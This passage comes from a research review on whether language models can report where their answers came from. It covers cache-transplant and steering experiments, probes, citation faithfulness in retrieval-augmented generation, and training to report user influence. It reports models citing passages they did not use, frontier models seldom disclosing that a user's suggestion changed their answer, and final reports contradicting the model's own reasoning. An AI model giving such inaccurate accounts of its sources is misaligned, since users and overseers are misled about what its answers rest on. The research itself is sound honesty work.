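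One reason might be that the model doesn't understand what the question means by "relied on". Zhou and colleagues tested this by putting the dependence standard into the instructions. They told models to name only information that, if missing, would have changed their answer, and to write "none" if their answer would have been the same, even when the information agreed with that answer. They had not trained the models to report sources. The results below are for 500 trivia questions with users' suggestions.

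| Model | Balanced accuracy, ordinary instruction | Balanced accuracy, standard spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Spelling out the standard helped only the smallest Qwen model, and only slightly, as it still credited just 23 percent of the influential suggestions. Qwen3-14B credited 93 percent of them, but also 44 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. Misunderstanding the question is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. The models may be unable to predict what they would have answered without the suggestion, or they may have this ability but not use it when asked about sources.

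Zhou and colleagues also asked the untrained models whether they knew the answer, and treated a low probability of "Yes" as a sign that the suggestion had influenced the model's answer. They scored this method only on answers that agreed with the suggestion, where agreement alone doesn't show whether the suggestion had any influence. For Qwen3-8B, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on the same 500 questions, while the model's own source reports on agreeing answers scored 0.51. So the model had some information relevant to whether its answer depended on the suggestion, which its replies reflected when it was asked if it knew the answer but not when it was asked for its source.

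The comparison is inexact because the researchers chose the cutoff for "low probability" that worked best on those same questions, and they scored the method on answers from a fine-tuned version of the model. For the other two models, asking whether they knew the answer did about as well as their source reports, scoring 0.65 against 0.63 for Qwen3-14B and 0.58 on both methods for the DeepSeek model. The failure to use available information may therefore be specific to Qwen3-8B.

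The Monopoly case shows the same failure in a single conversation. At the end of its reasoning, the model attributed the answer to "my own knowledge of the Monopoly game components", but in its final report it credited the user's suggestion and added that it would not have given the answer without that suggestion. It contradicted its own reasoning even though fine-tuning on source reports had taught it the form of a correct report.

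*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found a comparable gap between what models can state about sources and what they use when choosing between them. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters could identify which source had the better track record 99 to 100 percent of the time, but swapping the track records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Similarly, a model might be able to predict what it would answer without a document but fail to use that prediction when reporting where its answer came from.

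### An argument against the connection

Even if every premise held, the argument would establish only that a model can report what its answers depend on. A thought experiment shows why this doesn't extend to reporting how the model produced those answers or how it acquired its knowledge.

Suppose that models A and B give the same output for every possible input. When asked for the capital of France, both answer "Paris", but both answer "Tokyo" if a document in the prompt gives Tokyo as the capital. When the document gives Paris, A copies the word from it, while B recalls the word from its weights. If we then ask each model where its answer came from, A and B must give the same report, because the report is also an output. B is wrong if they report "context", and A is wrong if they report "knowledge". They can both avoid a false report only by declining to give a definite answer.

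Both models could also predict their own behavior perfectly. Since their outputs are always the same, a correct prediction about A is also correct about B. A model can therefore predict itself perfectly and still give a false report about its process.

The same reasoning applies to training. If A learned about Paris from an encyclopedia and B learned about it from a news archive, they will give the same reply when asked which source they learned from, and that reply can't be right for both. The reasoning doesn't apply to dependence, because the two models would answer identically in every rerun. Any text that influences A therefore also influences B, so the same report can be correct for both.

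Self-prediction has a further limit when knowledge comes from training. An experimenter can test the effect of a document in a prompt by removing it, but testing the effect of a training document this way would require training the model again without it. A model that tried to predict the result would be predicting the behavior of a different model, with different weights, so its ability to simulate itself would no longer give it an obvious advantage.

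### Internal evidence of origin

The thought experiment shows that knowing one's own outputs is not enough to know their origin. It leaves open whether models can report process or history, because a model might have other evidence. Copying and recalling are different computations and may leave different activations behind, which could affect the source report because the same network produces it. A might then report "context" and B "knowledge", but the thought experiment rules this out by assuming that the two models give the same output for every input.

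Whether real models have such evidence, and whether their source reports use it, are questions for experiments.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for such evidence in nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave each model short Wikipedia passages to continue and recorded how its activations differed with and without the passage in the context. They treated the half of the 250 passages from before March 2017 as part of the model's training data, and the half from after February 2018 as new to it. They then trained classifiers to separate the two groups.

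Each classifier's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen passage from one group above a randomly chosen passage from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Classifiers using changes in activations scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods using only the probability the models assigned to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Adding features of the models' outputs barely improved the classifiers. If the two groups differ in whether the models had seen the passages, the models' activations contain evidence of past exposure that their outputs hardly reveal.

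They may not differ in this way. The models came out in 2024, so their training data probably included many Wikipedia pages written after February 2018. The classifiers may partly have been separating older text from newer text. A control with passages on similar topics gave similar scores, but it didn't match the passages by date. The method also failed on another benchmark, MIMIR. As Yu and colleagues point out, having seen a passage in training only makes it possible for a model to answer from memory, so their classifiers can't determine which source a particular answer used.

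Afendulev and colleagues directly tested whether models use internal evidence when they report where their answers came from. They altered the internal state left over from answering, without changing any of the visible words, and the models' source reports changed. In that setting, then, the reports depended on more than the text of the conversation. The reply to the thought experiment depends on this kind of evidence, but the evidence has little to do with self-prediction. A model that reads a trace of how it produced "Paris" doesn't need to predict what it would have said to another prompt.

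### How people judge where a memory came from

People often know what they would say without knowing where they learned it. Someone can easily predict their own answer to "What is the capital of France?" but may be unable to name the book, lesson or conversation that taught them. Psychologists use the term source amnesia for remembering a fact but not how one learned it. Memory for sources tends to decline in old age, possibly more than memory for the facts themselves.

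Brain injury can produce a more extreme separation. Chauvet cites K.C., a patient who kept much of his general knowledge from before his accident, including knowledge about himself, but couldn't recall any event he had experienced. He could still use facts he had learned, but he couldn't remember learning them. In people, at least, knowing a fact doesn't guarantee knowing where it came from.

According to *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), when people identify the source of a memory, they usually infer it from features such as sounds, images, a sense of place, emotions and traces of their own reasoning. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and who may conclude that it came from the radio rather than television. Memories of imagined events tend to contain less sensory detail and more traces of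 mental effort than memories of real events, which helps people tell them apart.

People also rely on plausibility to judge where they learned something. As *Source memory for advertisements* explains, someone may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even if they don't remember reading it. This works well but leads to mistakes when a source publishes something unexpected.

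These two kinds of inference differ in whether they depend on privileged access, which matters for language models. The conclusion about the radio does, because only the person remembering the news story can tell that the memory has sound and no pictures. Anyone who knows the newspaper's politics could make the guess about the left-wing statement. Both conclusions might be correct, and the person might express them with equal confidence.

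Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their own behavior by inferring a plausible cause, without direct access to the real one. In one experiment, students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across all such questions, learning the related pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. But when asked why they had given an answer, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

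The experiment resembles a removal test, except that it compares people who saw a list of words with people who didn't, because researchers can't make a person forget the list and answer again. The comparison shows that the words influenced the group's answers, but not which students would have said "Tide" anyway. For some of them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the true explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of their thoughts, feelings and plans, which would include much of what they are about to say. But they claimed that people have little direct access to the processes that produce these things, and explain them with general ideas about what would influence anyone. As evidence, they reported that observers who had only a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants.

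## Reports of whether an answer came from a document or from training

A language model that reports "context" might only be guessing at a plausible source, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students seem to have guessed at a plausible cause. It can see both the document and its answer, so it would only need to check whether the document contains the answer. Afendulev and colleagues tested this by letting a model finish its answer, altering the internal state left over from answering, and then asking for the source.

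### The key-value cache

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process each token using the tokens before it. At every layer, a transformer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, an operation called attention compares that token with the earlier keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets, then combines the earlier values in those proportions. A token's keys and values stay the same as the conversation continues, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

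The cached keys and values for a word depend on everything that came before it. For example, "What is the capital of France?" produces different keys and values after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. An experimenter can therefore keep every word of a conversation and replace the cached entries for some of those words with entries from another conversation. This separates the text a model can read from the state it built up while reading and answering.

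### Three possible mechanisms

Afendulev and colleagues consider three ways a model might produce its report. It might re-read the document when asked for the source and check whether the answer is there. It might compare the answer with what it learned in training, replying "knowledge" for "Paris" and "context" for "Tokyo". Or the cache might contain a source trace, information about the answer's origin left over from answering, which the model uses when asked for the source.

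Editing the cache should have a different effect under each mechanism. If the model re-reads the document, swapping the document after the model answers should change the report. If it infers the source from the answer, the report should stay the same as long as the answer does. If it uses a trace stored in the cached entries for the question and answer, moving those entries to another conversation should produce the same report there.

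### Facts, documents and models

The experiment starts from 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each fact has seven one-sentence documents. One states the fact, two contradict it, two state a fact about something else, and two contain nothing relevant, such as the sentence about snow. All seven have the same number of tokens, so the question and answer occupy the same positions in each run, and the researchers can copy cache entries between runs of the same fact.

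The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. The models had to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. The researchers counted whichever word the model gave the higher probability, "context" or "knowledge", as its source report. This matched, in at least 99.6 percent of cases, the word the model wrote when replying freely.

They then kept only the runs in which the model gave both the answer and the report expected for that kind of document. Between 92 and 100 percent of runs passed, except for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts. There, 81 to 82 percent passed, mainly because the model refused to answer in the others. The percentages below cover only the runs that passed.

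### Changing the document after the answer

Afendulev and colleagues tested models that had answered from a document, for example by answering "Tokyo" after reading that the capital of France is Tokyo. They either removed the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of a sentence about Canada, leaving the entries for the question and answer unchanged. All four models still reported "context" as the source of the answer in every run. The models could quote the replacement sentence when asked, so a failure to read it doesn't explain the result.

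The reverse edit had no effect either. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then inserted a document stating that the capital of France is Paris, the model never switched to reporting "context" as the source. The models therefore don't report a source just by checking the document present when they are asked.

The original document may still have affected the report through the cache entries for the question and answer, which the model computed after reading the document. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) found a similar pattern for other decisions. When a field in the prompt was changed, updating only that field's cache entries recovered almost none of the change in the model's decision, because the entries for later tokens already held conclusions based on the old text. Recomputing those later entries recovered all of it.

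### Moving the cache between conversations

The main experiment transplants the cached entries for the question and answer. One such transplant goes as follows:

1. In the donor run, the model reads "The capital of France is Paris," answers "Paris" and, when asked, reports "context".
2. In the recipient run, it reads "Snow melted slowly on the hills," answers "Paris" and reports "knowledge".
3. The researchers go back to the point in the recipient run just after the answer. They replace the keys and values of the question and answer, at every layer, with those from the donor run. They leave the entries for the sentence about snow as they were.
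4. They ask the source question again. The model now reports "context", although the only document in the conversation is about snow.

In every eligible pair of runs, on all four models, the report after the transplant matched the donor run's report. The same happened when the researchers transplanted in the opposite direction and when they used irrelevant facts instead of neutral sentences. Transplants between runs with the same kind of document changed no reports, so the copying itself did not cause the changes.

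The transplant does not change the visible text of the recipient run. Neither re-reading the document nor judging the answer "Paris" can therefore fully explain why the report changes, though Afendulev and colleagues allow that either might contribute to the cached state. The experiment is strong evidence for a source trace, meaning a state that the model forms while answering and that later affects its report.

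Most of the trace seems to be in the entries for the question. On three of the models, transplanting these alone changed 75 to 100 percent of reports, while transplanting the answer's entries alone changed at most 3 percent. On OLMo-3.1-32B, when the recipient had an irrelevant document, transplanting the question's entries alone changed only 30 percent of reports from "knowledge" to "context". Transplanting the answer's entries alone changed none, but transplanting both changed all of them. These results don't establish whether the trace forms before the model finds its answer, because the question's entries include those for the last token before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word.

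The result also holds for longer documents. With Wikipedia paragraphs from the DynamicQA question set, between 97.2 and 100 percent of reports followed the donor, depending on the model and the pair of documents. Removing or replacing a false paragraph after the model had answered left at least 98.4 percent of "context" reports unchanged.

Self-reports don't always depend on an earlier state in this way. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. The ratings were weakly related to the probes' readings from before the question and much more strongly to those from after it. Asking the question had shifted the readings. With source reports, the transplanted state comes from before the source question, so the question can't have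 created it.

### Steering the trace

Afendulev and colleagues next looked for the part of the cache responsible for the effect. For the two smaller models, they averaged the values in runs with a true document and in runs with an irrelevant one, and took the difference as a direction. They then added some multiple α of it to the values for the question and answer in a different run:

edited value = original value + α × (average value after a true document − average value after an irrelevant document)

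Adding the difference should make the model report "context", and subtracting it should make it report "knowledge". The researchers calculated the directions from some kinds of fact, such as capitals and languages, and tested them on others, such as painters and inventors. A direction that only encoded something about capitals would be unlikely to work on painters.

| Edit made after the answer | Reports that changed |
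|---|---|
| Removing or replacing the document | 0% |
| Transplanting the question and answer cache from a run with the opposite report | 100% |
| Transplanting it from a run with the same kind of document | 0% |
| Steering along the fitted direction, α = 3 | 98.9–100% |
| Steering along random directions of the same size, α = 3 | at most 1.1% |

The effect of steering depended on its strength and on the model. At α = 1, where the edit is as large as the average difference between the two kinds of run, steering produced "context" reports for 43 percent of irrelevant documents on OLMo-3-7B and 5 percent on Qwen3-8B. At the strengths that changed every report for irrelevant and false documents, both models could still repeat their answer and quote the document word for word, which suggests that the larger edits did not work by disrupting the model generally.

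A more exact test avoids enlarging the difference at all. The researchers transplanted the whole question and answer cache, then restored only the part lying along the fitted direction to what it had been in the recipient run. For values, the calculation is

restored value = v_D − (v_D · u)u + (v_R · u)u

where v_D is the donor's value, v_R is the recipient's value and u is the fitted direction scaled to length 1. They made a similar edit to the keys. Restoring this one component at each position reduced the share of changed reports from 100 percent to 1.1 percent on OLMo-3-7B and to zero on Qwen3-8B. Transferring only this component, and nothing else from the donor, changed 97.9 and 100 percent of reports.

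Measured by squared size, the fitted directions accounted for only about 12 to 16 percent of the difference between the two runs' values and 25 to 36 percent of the difference between their keys. When the researchers restored other directions that covered a comparable share, at least 94.7 percent of reports still changed. The effect therefore depends on which part of the cache the researchers alter, not just on how much.

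The researchers also steered the two models while they were answering. They gave each model a document that contradicted what it knew and tested whether steering would change its answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris" or the reverse. The steering always opposed the instructions. When the researchers told the models to follow the document but steered them toward their own knowledge, 71 percent of OLMo's answers and 51 percent of Qwen's switched. When they told the models to distrust the document but steered them toward it, 85 percent and 73 percent switched. Steering in random directions switched at most 4.1 percent of answers, except that it switched 24 percent of OLMo's answers toward the document.

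The directions that control the report also affect where the answer comes from, so they are less likely to affect only the choice between the words "context" and "knowledge". But this doesn't show that the trace records which source the model used, because a signal that the document is relevant would probably also lead a model to answer from the document and credit it afterwards.

### What the percentages measure

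The 100 percent figure for transplants is the share of reports that changed when the researchers changed the cache, counting only runs they had selected because the report was the expected one. It does not measure how accurate the models' source reports are. Measuring accuracy requires labels that don't depend on the report, such as those from Zhou and colleagues' removal test.

The experiments also used only one wording of the source question, with two possible replies. A model might answer differently if asked "How do you know?" or if it could say that both sources contributed. The steering results come only from the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Afendulev and colleagues make no claim about how reliable source reports are in ordinary use.

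### Whether the trace records use or availability

The main uncertainty is whether the trace represents that the model took its answer from the document, or only that a document containing the answer was available. In the experiment, the two nearly always occur together. The true and false documents contain the model's answer, and the model is instructed to use them. The irrelevant and neutral documents don't contain it, so the model can't have taken it from them. A direction calculated from the difference between true and irrelevant documents could therefore represent either.

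Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the use of a document from its availability by keeping the document fixed and changing the instructions. With the Tokyo document, one instruction led the model to answer "Tokyo" and another, which warned that the document might be wrong, led it to answer "Paris". They calculated a new direction from this contrast, after subtracting the effect of the instructions with an irrelevant document. The new direction, applied to the answer's values alone at α = 3, changed 77 percent of Qwen3-8B's "context" reports for true documents to "knowledge", compared with 24 percent for the original direction. On OLMo-3-7B, it did slightly worse than the original, changing 31 percent of reports compared with 38 percent.

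The new direction could represent either whether the model used the document or whether the document contained the answer. The document was available both times and the model used it only once, but the two answers also differed, because "Tokyo" was in the document and "Paris" was not. The researchers accept that neither contrast isolates use.

The difficult case is when a document correctly states a fact, but the model recalls it from training anyway. Under the process standard, which judges a report by the source the model used, "context" would then be a false report. The model would still give that report if the trace represents only whether the fact was available in the document. This would mislead the hospital that needs to know whether a model is using its current guidelines.

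A model might report its internal state accurately and still mislead the user. The state would indicate only that the document contains the answer, but the user would take the report to mean that the model got the answer from the document. Training the model to match its reports more closely to that state wouldn't help. The model would need either a state that distinguishes using the document from having the answer available in it, or a more cautious report, such as that the document supports the answer.

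### Citations for answers from memory

Models sometimes cite documents they didn't use, at least by one behavioral test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied the citations that models give in retrieval-augmented generation. They replaced a number in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and had the model answer again. For example, if passages about the 2016 Olympics now give the year as 2029, a model that answers "2029" relied on the passages, while one that still answers "2016" relied on memory.

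Across five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of classifiable claims came from memory. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a source for 89 to 100 percent of their claims from memory, within a few percentage points of the rate for claims that followed the provided passages. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing from a citation about whether the model had relied on memory.

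The test may overstate how often models ignore unaltered passages, because a model might read an altered passage but fall back on memory if the new date is implausible. Consistent with this, 16.3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory when Abbas and colleagues changed dates by more than a century. The share was lower, but still 4.6 percent, when they changed dates by two to five years.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Such citations can arise when a model writes its answer first and then attaches whatever passage looks close enough. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse. This is unsurprising, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes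 from memory or from a passage.

A model may also use different computations to cite a source and to produce the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) altered activations in Llama-3.1-8B to find which components determine whether the model adds a citation. Many components contributed, and none determined the result alone. The study didn't identify the components that produce the answer, so it doesn't show how much the two sets overlap. Adding a citation in a required format also differs from answering a direct question about the source, and the source trace may affect one task more than the other.

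### What probes can detect

Even if a model can't report which source it used, its activations might contain the information. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find it. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, they gave four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters a false statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", followed by a prompt to complete the same sentence. They labeled the source as the context if the model answered "Japan", and as the model's own knowledge if it gave the same answer as it would have without the statement.

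They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's activations, and tested them on kinds of fact absent from the probes' training. The best result was 87 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It came from Pythia-1.4B, using activations at the words that express the relation, such as "is a citizen of". As a check, they also probed the first token, which the model processes before it reaches the false part of the statement, and those probes performed at chance, as expected.

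Because the two sources always disagreed, these probes may have detected which answer the model was about to give, or how it was resolving the conflict. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by giving the model only one usable source at a time. They chose a name in a Wikipedia passage and tested whether the model could recall it without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in for the model to read. They then asked the model to supply the name.

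Probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B distinguished answers that came from a document from answers that came from training, with a macro-F1 of up to 0.96. Macro-F1 averages performance on the two classes, and a perfect score is 1. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording gave some clues but not enough to explain the probes' scores. On conflict prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, the new probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 without being trained on conflicts, while the older method scored 0.64 to 0.76.

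But in the training data, the model used the passage exactly when the passage contained the answer, so the probe could have learned to detect whether the answer was in the passage rather than whether the model used it. In one of several tests of this, Brink and colleagues paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages. The probe attributed 92 percent of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that there was a passage. When the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.72, which was still much better than chance but showed that the probe was partly sensitive to those words.

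In another test, the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it. The probe classified 87 percent of these answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that the probe doesn't merely detect whether the model knows the fact, and that models tend to use the passage when both sources are available. The first conclusion follows from this result. The second depends on the probe being right about these answers, for which there is no independent label of the source, and a probe that detected whether the passage contained the answer would give much the same result.

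Abbas and colleagues had the opposite problem because their detectors tended to measure what a model knew. The best ones compared the model's output probabilities with and without the passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, such a detector had an AUC of 0.78, which fell to 0.65 among the 220 claims the model could produce without any passage. Knowing a claim made the model more likely to answer from memory, but it still followed the altered passage for 191 of those 220.

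Abbas and colleagues found that output probabilities measured only with the passages present were no better than guessing on five of the six models. Brink and colleagues' probes succeeded, also with the passage present, but they used internal activations, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Yu and colleagues also used internal activations in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. For each layer, they measured how much a passage shifts the activations along a chosen direction. Their classifiers still separated supposedly familiar passages from unfamiliar ones when models summarized the passages or answered questions about them, with AUCs of about 0.82 to 0.97 on six models. To locate this information, they added random noise to groups of layers in three models. Noise in the first few layers reduced the AUC by 0.26 to 0.41, but noise in later layers that had seemed informative reduced it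 by only about 0.02 to 0.05. The information seems to be spread over many layers.

The labels in this work reflect only whether the information was probably in the model's training data, so the work concerns whether the model could have answered from memory. The source trace may instead concern whether a document was available. In either case, the model may not have used the available source to answer.

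In all of this probing work, a classifier identifies the source, and the model's own report might differ. In their steering experiments, Afendulev and colleagues found that changing one kind of internal state changes what the model reports. Brink and colleagues studied different models, and it is unknown whether their probes detect the same state.

### Whether the trace gives privileged access

The trace of where an answer came from is internal to the model, but that is not enough for privileged access if an outside model could give the same reports from the conversation alone.

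In Afendulev and colleagues' experiment, an outsider could predict the model's report by answering "context" if the document contains the answer and "knowledge" otherwise. This rule gives the expected report for every kind of document they used. They kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report, so the rule would match the model's report in every unedited run. The model uses the trace to produce its report, but it has no advantage over the outsider.

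The transplants make the model's report differ from a reader's by making the model's report wrong. When the only document is about snow and the model reports "context", a reader can see that the report is false. The transplant is good evidence that the model relies on its cached state rather than just responding to cues in the prompt, as models did in some of the cases Singh and colleagues examined. But it doesn't show that relying on this state makes the report more accurate.

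Afendulev and colleagues did not compare the models' reports with those of a second model reading the same conversations. Such a comparison can weaken the evidence for self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions correlated with their own behavior at 0.24, which alone might suggest modest self-knowledge, but the average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behavior at 0.35.

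An experiment whose text contains no clue would test privileged access better. *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes close. The researchers added the pattern for a concept to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the prewritten first exchange of a conversation. They removed the pattern before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept, so any ability to detect the injection must rely on the cache from the first exchange. But an injected pattern is an unusual disturbance, and detecting it may be easier than telling whether "Paris" came from a document or from training.

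For source reports, the comparison would need conversations in which the document contains the answer and the model also learned it in training. Researchers would have to establish which source produced the answer without relying on the model's report, perhaps by disabling the computation that copies from the document and checking whether the answer changes. They could then ask both the model and an outside model which source it was. The outside model would receive the same text in either case, so only the model that answered could have evidence of which one it was.

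## Reports of whether a supplied hint or passage changed the answer

The question of whether a supplied text changed the answer is closer to self-prediction than the other three questions about origin, because the model would only need to know what it would have answered without that text. Researchers have also compared models with trained outside models on this question, but not for reports about documents and training.

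### What current models disclose

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions, roughly half trivia and half about common misconceptions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. In every prompt, they told the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". They used another language model to judge whether that line credited the user. On a sample of these lines, its judgments matched one human annotator's 98 percent of the time and another's 94 percent.

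The score is again balanced accuracy, here the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of non-influential suggestions that it did not credit. A model that always credits the user scores 0.50, the same as one that never does. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most suggestions make no difference. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had only 126 influential cases among about 3,400 answers, so it would have been right about 96 percent of the time if it had always written "none".

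| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
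| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions less than a third of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of influential suggestions, but it also credited 65 percent of those that had made no difference, so its reports were little help in identifying which suggestions mattered. GPT-5.5 did best, though it missed nearly half of the influential suggestions. The models rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in their responses either. Some mentioned the user's suggestion without saying that the answer depended on it.

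These frontier models seldom adopted a wrong answer because the user suggested it. They did so for 0.6 to 5.9 percent of wrong suggestions on trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 percent on questions about misconceptions, compared with 24 percent across all questions for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Users of frontier models will therefore encounter this influence less often, but will usually get no warning when it occurs.

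The models may have the information despite their low scores. Zhou and colleagues also gave eight of the models an answer key in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92 percent of the 40 cases where the key was influential and in none of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.96. It credited only 8 percent of influential suggestions from users. When a neutral note in the system prompt supplied the answer, Gemini credited the note almost every time, whether or not the note had made a difference. The type of source seems to affect what Gemini reports at least as much as the source's influence does. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited the answer key when it was influential, but there were only 8 such cases for GPT-5 and 14 for GPT-5 mini.

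### Training models to report influence

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method called CREDIT, short for Counterfactual Relabeling for Dependence on Information Training. It uses a model's own answers to produce the correct source reports, so people don't have to label any examples:

1. The model answers a question that comes with a piece of external information and ends with a line naming what it relied on.
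2. The researchers have the model answer four times without the information and apply the influence rule.
3. They replace only the final line. If the information was influential, the new line names the source and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise the line says "none". The model's reasoning and answer stay as they were.
4. They fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

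The training information was a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search tool's output or another AI's answer. Because most information doesn't change the answer, the researchers kept every influential example but at most two non-influential examples for each influential one.

The table gives balanced accuracy for users' suggestions on 105 new trivia questions. The last column covers only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

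| Model | Before training | After training | After training, agreeing answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

On the 1,708 questions used for the frontier models, the trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, above every frontier model. The comparison favors the small models because the frontier models had only an instruction and no training for the task. Still, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can learn to give much better source reports than far more capable models give by default.

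Training changed the Qwen models' reports much more than their answers. A wrong suggestion turned a correct answer from Qwen3-8B into a wrong one 19 percent of the time before training and 18 percent of the time after. The trained model was more likely to report that the answer had come from the user.

#### What the model learned from the labels

The improvement depends on training labels that match what influenced each answer. To check whether learning the format of the final line was enough, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples but gave each one the final line of another example chosen at random. This model learned the format but still scored 0.50.

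Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning didn't improve the report that users see. The researchers added a sentence to the reasoning in each training example where the user's suggestion influenced the answer, saying that it was doing so. The model learned to acknowledge influence in its reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the accuracy of its final line, which users see, stayed at 0.50.

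One possible reason is that the final lines in this training data were still the model's own, and most of them were "none" even when the suggestion had influenced the answer. The researchers therefore repeated the training without rewarding the model for reproducing the final line. The scores were 0.73 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final line, so the old final lines did not explain the difference. The model had learned to recognize many influential suggestions in its reasoning without using this in its final line.

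Qwen3-8B often drafts a source report in its reasoning before giving one in its final line. After CREDIT training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26 percent of the responses that contained a draft, up from 2 percent before. This increase is unsurprising because CREDIT corrects only the final line. But it suggests that a model can learn to report accurately in one place without gaining a general ability to describe what influenced it.

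#### Agreement and dependence

A reader could get many of these reports right by crediting the user whenever the model's answer matches the suggestion. Applied to the trained models' answers, this rule scores 0.76 to 0.89 overall. It works very well for wrong suggestions, because a model that gives the suggested wrong answer usually got it from the user. On these, the rule scores 0.94 to 0.99, at least as high as CREDIT. On the largest question set, it also beats CREDIT overall for both DeepSeek models, which often can't answer correctly on their own.

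The rule fails when the suggestion is correct and the model may have known the answer anyway. For correct suggestions, it scores 0.53 to 0.58 on the Qwen models' answers, while the models' own reports after CREDIT score 0.72 to 0.83. The rule always credits the user when an answer agrees with the suggestion, so it scores exactly 0.50 on all such answers. The trained models' scores on these answers, in the last column of the table, therefore measure what they learned better than their higher overall scores do.

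A model could beat the rule by judging how likely it was to know the answer, but Zhou and colleagues found that CREDIT also beats asking the untrained model whether it knows the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the trained model's reports scored 0.80 on agreeing answers to 500 trivia questions, compared with 0.66 for asking the untrained model. Across the three models tested this way, CREDIT led by 0.11 to 0.17 on the two larger question sets. The trained reports therefore contain information that this simple question doesn't reveal.

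The remaining errors are more common when the model's own knowledge is uncertain. When Qwen3-8B's answer agreed with information that had made no difference, it wrongly credited the information 16 percent of the time if all four reruns gave the same answer, and 40 percent of the time if only three did. This pattern fits two explanations. The model may estimate how sure it is of the answer and credit the information when it is unsure. Or it may try to predict what it would have answered without the information, and do worse on questions where that answer varies.

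### Whether the training transfers to other sources

If a model had learned to predict how it would answer without the supplied information, the form of that information should matter little, because the same question remains once a suggestion is removed, whether it came from a user or a search tool. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on six kinds of source, including three that it never saw in training. The figures are again balanced accuracy.

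| Source of the suggested answer | Untrained | Trained on users' suggestions only | Trained on four kinds of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Search tool's output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
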